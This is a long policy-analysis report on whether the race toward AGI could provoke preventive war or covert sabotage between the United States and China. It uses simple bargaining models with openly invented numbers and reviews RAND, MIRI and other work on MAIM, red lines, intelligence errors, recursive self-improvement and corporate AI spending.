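1. **The expected shift in power.** The risk is highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect these to come quickly and to last.
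2. **The effectiveness of prevention.** The attacker has to believe that force will actually forestall its decline.
3. **The cost of prevention.** This depends on the method, since a missile strike and a covert cyberattack carry very different risks.
4. **The perceived inevitability of conflict.** A leader may expect the rival to start a war once it is stronger, or to make excessive demands without one.

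The first and third variables correspond to Δ and c in the small model. The second resembles the number of periods for which a strike works in Debs and Monteiro's game. The fourth affects what peace will be worth after the shift, which made a large difference in Powell's version of the model.

A preventive attack becomes likely only when these conditions occur together. As Clark quotes them, Burdette and Demelash think that leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they believed both that AGI would leave them at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction and that force could prevent this without leading to a general war. A nuclear power considering an open attack on another would find the second very hard to believe.

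That helps explain why Burdette and Demelash judge war unlikely in absolute terms after working through three scenarios in which preventive pressures might lead to it. They also find that a state is more likely to fight to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from gaining one.

One possible reason for this second finding comes from the small model. Under the speed condition, a dominant state tolerates less decline, and a state with the only AGI would probably be much stronger than its rivals. Suppose δ is 0.9 and c is 0.2, numbers again invented for this report. A state with an even chance of winning a war would accept a drop of up to 0.078 in that chance. A state with an 80 percent chance would accept a drop of only 0.044, or 0.033 if AGI also halved its cost of fighting. Leaders who already had AGI would also know what it could do, whereas leaders trying to prevent a monopoly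 would have to act on a forecast.

The United States, however, lost the best-known nuclear monopoly in 1949 without attacking the Soviet Union. If Bas and Coe are right that American leaders expected the monopoly to last longer, the owner of the first AGI could make the same mistake. The finding still suggests that the leading state is more likely to attack than a lagging China, and that the period after AGI arrives is riskier than the period before.

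### What leaders believe

Even if Fearon is right that no first strike would work, a government might still attack because it wrongly feared that its rival was about to make one possible. Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist with a chapter in the same volume as Fearon's, expects no AGI before the 2030s and thinks economies and armed forces would need more than a few years to absorb it. But he argues that the actual pace matters less for stability than what decision makers believe about it.

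Clark sees a dilemma for people who advise governments. If they convince leaders that AGI will be immensely powerful, they may also give those leaders a reason to attack. But keeping quiet is risky too because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, the complacency that makes preventive war less likely may lead governments to underestimate the danger of AI that escapes human control.

Uncertainty about AGI could make preventive attacks more or less likely. RAND's *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, an abstract reposted in Argentina, says that not knowing what AGI will do could make the pressure to attack especially strong. It could also discourage leaders from taking great risks over a danger whose size and timing are unclear. Sarah Kreps, another contributor to the volume, thinks a long ambiguous period before AGI would be the most dangerous one.

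China's leaders may not see the race as Americans do. Mueller suggests that they might be content to let the United States reach AGI first, expecting to copy the technology and put it to better use. In that case they would want to spy on American developers, and sabotage would be counterproductive. They might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI built by a private company. Mueller does not predict war. In July 2025 he and Burdette, with others, published an article on six ways AI could cause one "and why it probably won't." But he warns that the low probability depends on judgments inside a few governments, and those judgments can change faster than the technology.

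### The missing second strike

The RAND criticism of MAIM began in the month the proposal appeared, when Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) responded to Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. Mazarr later restated the RAND objections in his own essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

Their central objection is that MAIM reverses what made nuclear deterrence stable by requiring each state to stay ready to strike first. Both superpowers experimented with ways to escape the other's retaliation, but their senior leaders recognized that a large first strike would be futile.

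Such a posture would also need a clear trigger, and Mazarr thinks AI has none. Intelligence about a rival's progress would rarely be reliable enough to justify starting a war. He and his colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror," in which each government would watch the other's developers with growing suspicion and might misread an ordinary advance as the decisive one.

The threat of attack may also be weakest when it matters most, because a state that reached superintelligence before its rival attacked might be able to block the attack. If leaders on both sides expect this, the threat gives the leading state a reason to develop superintelligence faster and its rival a reason to strike early.

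Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr also say the threat is not credible, which is hard to reconcile with their fear that it would leave both sides ready to strike at the slightest provocation. A government that doesn't believe an attack will come has little reason to panic about one. Both criticisms can be true if the threat is too doubtful to stop a determined developer but plausible enough to frighten a government in a crisis. That is possible, but the danger would then depend heavily on the quality of each side's intelligence and the temperament of its leaders.

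### Restraint and resilience

Mazarr proposes an alternative he calls Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI progress, and would show restraint in using new capabilities. The United States would also improve its intelligence on foreign AI, keep investing to avoid falling decisively behind, and prepare its society for serious disruption. Mazarr considers this preparation the most important part. It includes dispersing and protecting data centers, much stronger cybersecurity, and disaster recovery plans.

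The proposal involves a promise not to attack, which reassures the state that is ahead, and a promise that the leader will not dominate later, which the state that is behind needs. Fearon's commitment problem makes the second promise hard to believe. Mazarr acknowledges that the two countries trust each other too little for promises alone to work.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) focuses on how American policymakers could convince adversaries that the United States would not trample them if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. The paper presents restraint as one option to weigh against others, including never developing such an advantage. Its most useful suggestion is that even without complete trust, a modest rise in an adversary's confidence in American restraint could be enough to keep it from war.

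The nuclear example from the previous section, with its invented numbers, shows how this could work. War is worth −2 to the declining state. If a dominant rival would take everything in dispute and impose a further loss of 0.5 in every later period, peace is worth 1 − 9 × 0.5 = −3.5, and the declining state attacks. If the declining state sees a one-in-three chance that the rival will stop short of the further loss, peace is worth 1 − 9 × 0.5 × ⅔ = −2, the same as war. The rival's reassurance needs to be only slightly more believable than that for the declining state to prefer peace. But if the further loss were 1 in every later period, the required chance would be two in three, so reassurance is harder when the feared loss is larger.

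*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) relies less on trust and draws inspiration from the changes that stabilized the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War. The United States would make its AI industry resilient enough to deter attacks and limit disruption, and develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI-enabled weapons. The strategy is meant to avoid disaster whichever course the technology takes and to keep American options open, rather than to win the race or slow it.

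Countering the adversary's weapons would reduce America's reason to attack, since a rival's breakthrough would threaten the country less. Hardening would reduce what others could gain by attacking the United States, but it would not make them less afraid of American AGI. It also takes time, and a rival that saw its chance disappearing might attack before the work was finished.

Making the AI industry more resilient can also make it harder to reassure rivals. Mazarr wants the United States to offer transparency about its posture, yet he lists hiding parts of the AI industry among the ways to protect it. If both countries hid more, each would know less about the other. In Debs and Monteiro's game, poor detection makes mistaken attacks possible. Spreading data centers over many known sites would avoid this problem, while secret sites would make it worse.

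### Where the views part

The disagreement is partly about how fast power would shift. Supporters of MAIM fear an abrupt change, and Clark, drawing on Burdette and Demelash, thinks the risk of attack would rise if AI improved itself and quickly altered the military balance. If AI spread slowly through economies and armed forces, other states would have time to catch up. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive in this slower way, unevenly and in many small steps, so on speed he agrees with those who think the nuclear model overstates the danger. Unlike them, he thinks threats of prevention could create a crisis that the technology itself would not. Fearon thinks a nuclear deterrent would survive even a sudden advance. Evidence of slow progress would therefore weaken the case for MAIM, but it would reassure Mueller only if leaders noticed and believed it.

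Fearon and Mueller also disagree about who can be deterred. Fearon is writing about governments considering an invasion or a nuclear first strike, which would expose them to retaliation. His reassurance does not extend to states that have neither nuclear weapons nor a nuclear-armed protector. Mueller is more concerned with an attacker that expects to stay hidden. A country could not bomb American data centers anonymously, but it might corrupt software or recruit an insider without leaving proof. He thinks attacks below some level carry little risk of nuclear retaliation, and that neither side would know that level in advance. Threatening to sabotage the attacker's AI in return might not help either, because a state that is losing the race may happily sacrifice its own AI to destroy a rival's more valuable one. Mueller compares this to trading a rook for a queen, an analogy he borrows from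 his work with Rehman and Mazarr.

Whether an attack would work depends on its goal. Mazarr says that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons, but Delaney considers AI computing concentrated enough to be fairly easy to damage. These claims conflict less than they seem to, because Delaney requires only a six-month delay, which an attacker might achieve by disabling a few important sites, while Mazarr has in mind a threat strong enough to enforce lasting limits on a rival. A short delay would be valuable mainly to a government that expected to use it to catch up.

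A rival may attempt an attack that is unlikely to succeed if it has little to lose. Mueller notes that defenses deter only if attempting an attack is expensive, and some ways of attacking AI need very small investments. If success would be worth 1 to the attacker, an operation with a 2 percent chance of success is worth attempting whenever the attacker expects to lose less than 0.02 from mounting it and from the victim's response (these numbers are also invented). An explicit red line might increase that expected loss by making retaliation more credible, but the attacker would also learn from it how far it could safely go.

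The downsides of preventive action differ so much by method that conclusions about war may not apply to sabotage. Burdette and Demelash's paper later appeared as *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, and its summary now compares the likelihood of preventive "attacks" rather than preventive "war." In both versions, they specifically call war unlikely in absolute terms. Covert sabotage could be considerably more common, and Fearon's argument about nuclear deterrence gives little reason to expect otherwise.

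## Whether gradual progress removes the moment to strike

In the nuclear models, the weapon arrives suddenly, so a rival has a last moment to act. If AI instead advances in many small steps, as Mazarr expects, a declining state may never reach a point where it must either fight or give up. But small steps can add up quickly, and the small model in the first section gives the conditions under which they do so too quickly for peace to hold.

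### The same loss at different speeds

With the invented baseline numbers, the declining state has a 0.6 chance of winning a war, fighting reduces its payoff by 0.2 per period, and it values each period at 0.9 of the one before. A sudden drop of 0.4 in its chance of winning led to war. If a period lasts one year and the same drop is spread evenly over eight years, the declining state never attacks. Its chance of winning falls by 0.05 a year, less than the 0.067 it will accept, and that limit rises as it weakens because it has less to gain by fighting. If the drop takes two years, its chance of winning falls by 0.2 a year and it attacks at once. With these numbers, peace holds only if the shift takes at least six years.

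To keep the peace over the eight years, the rising state must give its rival 85 percent of the disputed benefits in the first year and five points less each year after that. The share is still 50 percent in the eighth year, and then it drops to nothing. If the rising state offered only 40 percent in the first year, which is what its rival could get by force, the rival would attack even though the shift is slow. Gradual growth gives the rising state time to make these concessions, but its government has to agree to them, and a country that thinks it earned its lead in AI may see no reason to.

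Making the decline smoother does not help prevent war. If the two states bargained every month instead of every year, the limit would be about 0.0053 a month, or 0.063 a year, almost the same as before. Even a decline with no visible steps would lead to war if it were faster than that.

Progress may also speed up. Suppose that the declining state loses 0.02 in the first year and that the loss doubles every year.

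| Year | Chance of winning a war | Loss over the coming year | Largest loss it will accept | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.067 | Peace |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 0.069 | Peace |
| 3 | 0.54 | 0.08 | 0.073 | Attack |

The declining state attacks in the third year, when it has lost only six points and its rival has done nothing that looks like acquiring a weapon. Whether it attacks depends on how fast the shift is, and a continuous shift can be fast.

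This assumes that the declining state foresees the doubling. A government that expects the loss to grow each year by as much as it grew the year before would predict a loss of 0.06 in the third year and hold off. It would attack a year later, when its chance of winning had fallen to 0.46. A government that expects each year's loss to equal the last would still hold off in the fourth year. By the fifth, its chance of winning would be 0.30, and the rising state could match the value of war by giving up a single year's benefits. That government would have missed its opportunity, much as Bas and Coe think the United States did before 1949. A rival could therefore attack sooner if it sees evidence that AI is accelerating, or fail to act before a dangerous shift if it believes progress is steady.

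A loss of 0.2 from attacking is a reasonable assumption for sabotage or a limited war. If the attacker risks nuclear war, even a fast shift in power would not make an attack worthwhile unless the attacker feared that its rival would gain a decisive strategic advantage.

### Where to draw the line

A government that wants to deter a program has to say what it will respond to. Nuclear programs offer fairly good red lines, such as a test explosion or a stock of highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, see no equivalent in AI. If the United States moves toward superintelligence in small steps, China has no obvious point at which to object, and each step will look like a poor reason to start a conflict, a problem strategists call salami slicing.

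The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants states to prevent superintelligence, so it shares the aim of the MAIM proposal but doubts the method. Its paper *Refining MAIM* (2025) sets three conditions for a workable red line. The rival must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing the line, outsiders must be able to monitor the line, and the state that draws it must be able to explain it clearly.

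Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at a fleet of thousands of AIs that carry out AI research without human help. MIRI thinks that is about the latest point at which a state could react. A developer might move very quickly from automated programming, which everyone accepts, to a weapon that could disable a nuclear arsenal, and a rival would have to notice and respond in that time. The help that AI gives AI researchers also grows gradually. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff first wrote code themselves, then copied short pieces from chatbots, and since 2025 have used agents that can write and edit whole files. It would be hard to say when a foreign government should have objected.

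The line could instead apply to models capable of such research, before anyone deploys them. But models improve at many things together, so one trained to be the best at programming will probably be better at AI research too. The line would therefore cover ordinary commercial products. Developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, and a foreign intelligence service would know less than they do. Developers can also add to a model's abilities after training.

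Under the MAIM proposal, states would use the threat of sabotage to make rivals accept inspections. MIRI points out that this is circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish activity it can detect only through those inspections. The state could avoid this problem by threatening other targets, perhaps unrelated to AI, but that would be much closer to blackmail, which states have good reason to resist.

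In a reply under Wildeford and Delaney's article, a commenter who is evidently one of the MAIM paper's authors defends the original line. The commenter says that a period of fully automated research would probably last months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. The commenter adds that governments could revise their lines over time and discuss them through official and unofficial channels. This is a reasonable answer to the worry that nobody can state a line in advance. The reply is less convincing on detection, because a data center full of AIs doing research may look much the same from outside as one serving customers.

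MIRI would rather draw the line earlier, at the production of advanced chips or the concentration of large amounts of computing power in one place, because both are easier to see. This would delay some of the benefits of advanced AI. A state may also be unwilling to go to war over an early line. In the small model, suppose that a new data center has a one-in-ten chance of leading to the sudden loss of 0.4. The expected loss is 0.04, which is below the limit of 0.067, so the declining state would not fight over it, and its rival could work that out. There may be no line that is both easy to see and worth a war. This may partly explain why states do not already threaten or sabotage each other's AI programs, beyond imposing export controls, which is a question MIRI raises.

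Constant low-level interference might be the more likely outcome. MIRI reports that in two tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis as rival governments, the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both projects kept advancing, but more slowly. A state that expects sabotage only to slow its rival has less reason to wait for a decisive moment, because each act causes a small delay whenever it happens.

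### Missing a breakthrough and striking at nothing

In Debs and Monteiro's game, a rival can overlook a hidden weapons program, but it never sees signs of a program that does not exist. With AI, a rival could make either mistake. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) describes how each might happen. American spies might miss a powerful new model design in China, allowing China to achieve superintelligence before the United States could respond. Or they might see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it was surging ahead, when it was only preparing a national cloud computing service. Sabotaging that harmless project might provoke retaliation.

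Computing power, chips and data centers are the easiest signs of AI progress to watch, but they are imperfect. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with R1, a model that cost far less to build than comparable American ones, partly because of better algorithms. AI Frontiers recommends that governments also track algorithms, model designs, methods of learning from data, talent and energy. It expects progress toward superintelligence to come in rapid spurts, which might force a government to choose between striking on poor evidence and waiting for better evidence that comes too late. Each side would know that the other faced the same choice, which could give both a reason to strike first.

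Gradual progress makes false alarms more common because it produces many advances, few of which matter. Suppose that 10 out of 200 releases would bring the sudden loss of 0.4. Intelligence agencies recognize nine of those, but also raise false alarms over one in ten of the other 190, or 19. Only 9 of the 28 alarms, about a third, are real. With the baseline numbers, a one-in-six chance of such a loss is enough to justify an attack, so a government that followed the model would act on every alarm, and about two-thirds of its attacks would be responses to ordinary progress.

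Closer monitoring does not necessarily help. If the agencies flagged more releases and caught all ten dangerous ones, but raised twice as many false alarms, only 10 alarms in 48 would be real. That is still above one in six, so the government would keep attacking and would be wrong more often. More evidence of the same quality may therefore make matters worse; the government needs better evidence about which advances are dangerous.

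### Whether a shorter wait would be safer

Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that if states are most likely to misjudge each other while AI progress is unclear, it might be safer to get through that period quickly. She starts from the security dilemma, in which one state's steps to protect itself make others feel less safe. The dilemma is worse when nobody can tell what a rival's new capability is for or how far it has advanced. In Kreps's view, fast progress would help if other governments could follow it through published test results, computing power in use and what developers disclose about their models. AGI might then help leaders predict how a rival would read their actions, and several countries could run simulations on shared assumptions without giving up control of their own systems.

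On the face of it, this contradicts the speed condition, under which a faster shift is more dangerous. The two arguments concern different causes of war. In the small model, both states know exactly what is coming, and war results from the commitment problem. Kreps is worried about mistakes, which can happen in any year in which the facts are unclear. Suppose that each such year carries a 2 percent chance of a mistaken attack. Over 20 years the chance adds up to about 33 percent, and over five years to about 10 percent. But if squeezing the same progress into five years raised the yearly risk to 8 percent, the total would be about 34 percent and the hurry would have gained nothing. (These numbers too are invented.)

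Kreps's historical example somewhat weakens her argument. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. These crises all came after the atomic bomb was built. The bomb did not end the uncertainty, and the two countries learned to manage it only after years of experience and some very dangerous moments.

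Kreps's argument also requires rivals to be open while they race. She admits that a state may suffer if it reveals its progress and its rival does not, and that China might prefer secrecy. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI and another contributor to the volume, argues that the race makes companies and governments careless. He points out that developers now give outside testers days or weeks with a new model, whereas some companies used to hold models back for months. The volume's editors suggest that the disagreement depends partly on whether competition also makes openness less likely. It probably does, since a government that believes its lead is decisive has the most to lose by revealing it. Kreps's advice is sound if states arrange transparency first, but racing without it would leave them less time to do so.

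Kreps and Brundage also differ on how long the unclear period might last. Kreps assumed in 2025 that full AGI was 15 to 30 years away, while Brundage expected that by the end of 2027 AI would do almost all economically valuable computer work better and more cheaply than people.

### Nuclear programs also advance by degrees

Nuclear proliferation is more gradual than the contrast with AI suggests. Volpe (2017), in *Atomic Leverage*, describes it as a continuum of growing capacity that has political effects long before a country has a weapon. Japanese officials used the threat of an unrestricted civil nuclear program to press for the return of Okinawa, and Libya traded its centrifuges for sanctions relief in 2003. Volpe finds that a country has the most bargaining power at a middle level of capacity, because with too little its threat to build a bomb is not believable, and with too much it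 struggles to convince anyone that it will stop.

Most countries that could build a bomb have not done so. *Almost nuclear* (Fuhrmann and Tkach, 2015) counts 31 that developed the capacity between 1939 and 2012, of which only ten went on to acquire an arsenal. The count includes any country that had a working plant for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium, even a laboratory-scale one. According to a review from the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO), Fuhrmann finds in a later book that 13 countries reached partial latency, ten reached full latency and another ten became armed.

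A gradual program might attract attacks or deter them. Fuhrmann and Tkach found preliminary evidence of deterrence: countries with nuclear latency were an estimated 40 percent less likely, or nearly so, to be the target of military threats and clashes. This correlation may not show deterrence, because many latent states, such as Japan and the Netherlands, are rich American allies that few countries would have threatened anyway, and statistical controls may not fully account for that. The result also covers disputes of every kind, and preventive attacks on nuclear programs are too rare to affect it much.

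Fuhrmann's chapter *The logic of latent nuclear deterrence* argues that latency can make a country safer but can also cause instability. In an article for War on the Rocks, he explains that a country with an enrichment or reprocessing plant may be only a few months from a bomb, which makes its threat to build one in response to an attack credible. If it needed much longer, its enemy might expect plenty of chances to stop it. Being close to a bomb therefore helps protect a country, but getting close can be dangerous. Gradual progress did not prevent the attacks on Osirak and on Iran's nuclear sites, which both hit countries that had not built a bomb.

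A country can stop at nuclear latency, whereas frontier AI has no similar stopping point. The country can run an enrichment plant for decades without taking the next step toward a weapon, and its neighbors can get used to the plant. Some countries want enrichment mainly for fuel. According to RSIS (2026), a Singapore school of international studies, several are considering it because a coming American ban on Russian uranium could disrupt supplies. An AI developer that paused at a comparable stage would lose customers and fall behind its competitors. Volpe's bargain, in which a country gives up further progress in return for concessions, would be harder to reach over AI because the same stopping point would mean something different a year later.

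Volpe also finds that the middle zone consistently corresponds to the ability to make fissile material, across countries as different as Japan and North Korea. So gradual progress does not by itself rule out a red line. States found one in nuclear programs because every bomb needs fissile material, which is hard to make and possible to measure. Nobody has shown which AI input, if any, marks an equivalent point.

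### What the measurements show

By one broad measure, recent AI progress has been steady. The research group Epoch AI combines each model's results on many standardized tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. As of early September 2026, the best score had risen in a roughly straight line for two years, at 14 points a year. That period begins with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year.

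Progress on single tests can look much more abrupt. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) records a gain of 30 percentage points in one year on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, and concludes that AI is outpacing the benchmarks designed to measure it. The abruptness is partly a result of how tests work. If most questions on a test are about equally hard, models fail nearly all of them until they reach that level, and then their scores climb quickly towards the maximum. A government that watched one such test might see a breakthrough in a year when the broader index showed progress at its usual rate.

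METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, uses a different measure called the time horizon. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that a model completes with a 50 percent success rate. This is easier to interpret than a test score, but it is limited by the longest tasks in the collection. When a model succeeds at most of those, the evaluators know that its true horizon is longer but not by how much. Longer tasks are slow and expensive to prepare because a person may need days to complete each one. The measure is therefore least reliable for the newest models, the ones a worried rival most wants to know about.

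Whether progress counts as steady also depends on the scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* takes the logarithm of METR's time horizon, which turns doubling at a constant rate into a straight line. The same record would curve sharply upward if plotted in hours. The capabilities index has no natural unit. Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, explains that the scale sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only the distances between models are meaningful. Epoch recalculates the whole index as it adds models and tests, which can shift old scores by a few points. A straight line on this index cannot show that power is shifting at a constant rate.

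### Whether progress could start to sustain itself

The doubling example becomes much more relevant if AI speeds up its own development. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when this would produce a self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress keeps getting faster even with no additional researchers or computing power. Let A be algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a developer needs less computing power to train a model of a given ability. Let Ȧ be the rate at which A improves, and let C be the capability of the models. Progress accelerates on its own if

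ε(A→Ȧ) + ε(A→C) × ε(C→Ȧ) > 1.

Each ε is an elasticity, the percentage change in the second quantity when the first rises by 1 percent. The first term measures how past discoveries affect the search for new ones. In most industries it is well below 1, because people find the easy ideas first. The product measures the feedback loop through AI itself, in which better algorithms produce more capable models, which then find better algorithms.

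In an invented example, the first term is 0.4 and the two elasticities in the loop are 0.8 and 0.5. The total is 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, so each burst of progress dies down. If AI becomes more useful in research and the 0.5 rises to 0.9, the total is 1.12 and progress feeds on itself. The total can pass 1 without anything dramatic happening at that moment.

Cunningham and colleagues use data to estimate roughly that progress would become self-sustaining if a one-point rise in Epoch's index made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that the figure has been about 9 percent since coding agents appeared. On this estimate, the feedback from better AI to faster AI research is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, but it has been getting stronger. Shortages of data or computing power for experiments could hold it back, as could research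 tasks that still need human judgment. Past algorithmic progress also depended on ever more computing power, and limits on electricity and money may constrain that growth.

The difference between 9 and 15 deserves little weight. In a note for METR (2026), two members of the team call the calculation a very loose first draft. They do not find the evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They would like developers to publish more, such as how fast algorithms improve inside their laboratories and what share of technical advances comes from AI. A foreign government would find the same figures useful. It might be reassured by signs of a weak loop, but if the loop looked strong, it might conclude that it was running out of time.

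Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, gives theoretical reasons to doubt that an outsider could see when improvements in AI begin to build on themselves. He divides the extra research productivity a developer gains from an improvement in AI by the rate at which further progress gets harder. Improvements grow from one generation of models to the next if this ratio is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. The ratio need not pass 1 at any particular level of capability, and the result may at first look like ordinary progress. Rapid progress can also come from more money and computing power while the ratio stays below 1.

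The time needed to develop each new model limits how quickly growth can appear. In Burtsev's model, even an extremely fast research effort cannot amplify an improvement by more than a factor of R per development cycle, which is a maximum rate of ln(R)/τ for a cycle of length τ. If R is 1.2 and a cycle takes half a year, an improvement needs nearly two years to double in effect. These numbers are invented, and a higher R would shorten the delay. The amplification can also end when further progress becomes hard enough. A rival that struck when it first saw rapid growth might be responding to a burst that was about to fade, or to a process that had begun long before.

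If Burtsev is right, the point at which AI progress becomes self-sustaining, which is the closest thing AI has to a critical threshold, would make a very poor red line. Outsiders could not see it, and the developer might recognize it only after comparing several generations of models. This only partly weakens Hendrycks's suggestion, because he wants to draw the line at fully automated research, a way of working that outsiders could in principle observe. But progress might become self-sustaining before research is fully automated, or might still not be self-sustaining afterwards.

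### From test scores to military power

The Δ in the speed condition is the change in a state's chance of winning a war, which none of these measures tracks. A steady rise in the index might barely change that chance for years, because a state still has to turn a technical lead into military strength, as CNAS argues even of AGI. The same rise could also change it a great deal at once, for example if a new model could break into military networks that no earlier model could.

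Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as skill at improving AI algorithms, from the broad ones that matter to the wider economy. Progress could accelerate in the narrow capabilities without accelerating in the broad ones. Military skills, which depend on secret information and on equipment that developers rarely test, may progress differently from both. Published scores also leave out models that a government or company keeps to itself.

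A power shift depends on the gap between two states, which a chart of the world's best model does not show. Wildeford and Delaney put China about six months behind the United States in the years up to 2025. At 14 index points a year, a six-month lead is worth 7 points. If both countries keep improving at that pace, the lead stays at 7 points, and their relative position may hardly change even as their models improve. If the pace doubles for both, the same six months are worth 14 points. China would then be further behind in capability, though still six months behind in time. Whether it had reason to fear that would depend on what the extra 7 points allowed the United States to do.

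## Whether firms can be deterred as governments are

Companies make most of the decisions that widen or narrow the gap between American and Chinese AI. The nuclear models assume that a rival's threat falls on whoever pays for the program. A company's managers have much less to lose from a war than their government does, and may profit in the meantime.

### What a threat costs a firm

Suppose a government is considering a weapons program. It would gain 0.3 from the weapon, spend 0.1 on the program, and lose 0.8 in a war. These numbers are again invented, and 1 is still the value of everything the two states dispute for one period. The government ends up 0.2 better off if no attack comes but loses 0.9 if an attack ends the program, so it holds back if it expects an attack. Counting the damage of the war, which Debs and Monteiro's game leaves out, makes a government easier to deter.

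If a firm makes the investment instead, it also expects to come out 0.2 ahead, from sales to its customers, but it would bear only a tenth of the war loss, or 0.08, in damaged buildings and lost business. The rest of the country would bear the remainder. If the firm earns its profit before the attack, it ends up 0.12 ahead even when war is certain, so it invests unless its government stops it.

If the attack came before the firm had sold anything, the firm would also lose the 0.1 it had invested. That loss makes it possible to deter the firm, but only with a much more believable threat.

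| Investor | Result without an attack | Result with an attack | Chance of attack that deters it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government | +0.2 | −0.9 | above 18% |
| Firm that has not yet sold anything | +0.2 | −0.18 | above 53% |
| Firm that has already earned its profit | +0.2 | +0.12 | none |

The share of the damage a firm bears depends on the kind of attack. Suppose a rival sabotages the firm's own data center and does 0.3 of damage, of which the firm bears 0.25. The firm's profit would no longer cover its loss, so the threat deters it, even though the attack does less than half the damage of the war. This favors MAIM, which relies more on sabotage than on war. But a government that valued the firm's work could promise to compensate it, and the rival would then have to deter the government.

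### A power shift that no government chose

If a government cannot or will not stop its firms, the power shift is in effect exogenous, because it comes whatever that government decides about weapons. Debs and Monteiro found that a rival with good enough intelligence can prevent a program without a war. That result depends on the program costing something. Let r be what the developer earns back from sales. The target then leaves the technology alone only if

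(1 − s) δ[w(1) − w(0)] ≤ k − r,

where s is the chance of detection and k the cost of investing, as before. Once sales more than cover the cost, the right side is negative, and no level of detection satisfies the inequality.

In the first section's example, the weapon added 0.4 to what the target could secure, worth 0.36 after discounting. The program cost 0.1, and a war destroyed 0.2. If sales bring in 0.15, the target gains 0.05 from investing even when the rival attacks, so it invests. The rival then compares a shift worth 0.36 with a war that destroys 0.2, and attacks, even though both sides know all the facts. Paying the target slightly more than 0.05 not to invest would be far cheaper than war, but the profit recurs every period, so the rival would have to keep paying, and the money would have to reach the firms.

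The algebra would be the same for a state body that sold its models. Private ownership makes the problem worse because a firm also ignores most of the damage a war would do to its country.

If the shift in power is exogenous, a rising state can still avoid war by buying off its rival, provided the shift is slow enough. But the gains from AI go first to companies and their customers, while the government has to make any concessions over trade, territory or arms.

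### Who pays for frontier AI

The Manhattan Project cost the American government about $2 billion, or roughly $35 billion at today's prices. Companies did much of the work, but the government owned the plants and was the only customer. DuPont, which built and ran the plutonium works at Hanford, agreed to a fee of one dollar.

Private companies are spending far more on AI than the Manhattan Project cost. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the capital spending reported by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta and gets more than $210 billion for the third quarter of 2026, about six times the cost of the project. The four companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion for the year. According to *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, a Turkish summary of the same results, they spent $496.7 billion in the first nine months of 2026, up from $257.4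 billion in the same months of 2025. Their operations brought in $498 billion, just enough to have covered this spending without borrowing.

The companies report these unaudited figures each quarter, and totals differ. Fitzgerald's count for the nine months is over $515 billion, apparently because he includes more leased equipment. The comparison with the Manhattan Project also overstates spending on frontier models, since some of the money buys servers for ordinary cloud customers. Amazon's cloud business accounted for $51 billion of the company's $79 billion in the third quarter.

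Anthropic's filing for a stock market listing in October 2026 is the best evidence so far on whether a developer can cover its own costs. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO filing shows revenue surge, massive losses* gives revenue of $386 million in 2024, $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. (American rules require such filings to include audited accounts for full years, but half-year figures can be unaudited.) Anthropic lost $693 million on its operations in that half-year, compared with $8.1 billion in all of 2025. Its reported net loss was $80.7 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge that grew because the company had become more valuable.

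So r may already be close to k for at least one developer, though only if its growth continues. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, about 25 years of revenue at the rate of early 2026. OpenAI's position is harder to judge because it filed for its listing confidentially in June (Outlook India, *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check*).

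Investors can restrain these firms even when governments do not. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times, reports that the largest technology companies lost almost $900 billion in market value after the third-quarter results. Investors were reacting to rising costs. A believable threat to data centers might also slow a firm by making its capital more expensive. But a foreign government would have to make its threat public to have this effect, and so give up the advantages of covert sabotage.

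### What private investment tells a rival

A government reveals its intentions when it pays for a plant that is only useful for making bombs. Commercial AI investment reveals much less, because firms would build the same data centers whether or not their government had military plans.

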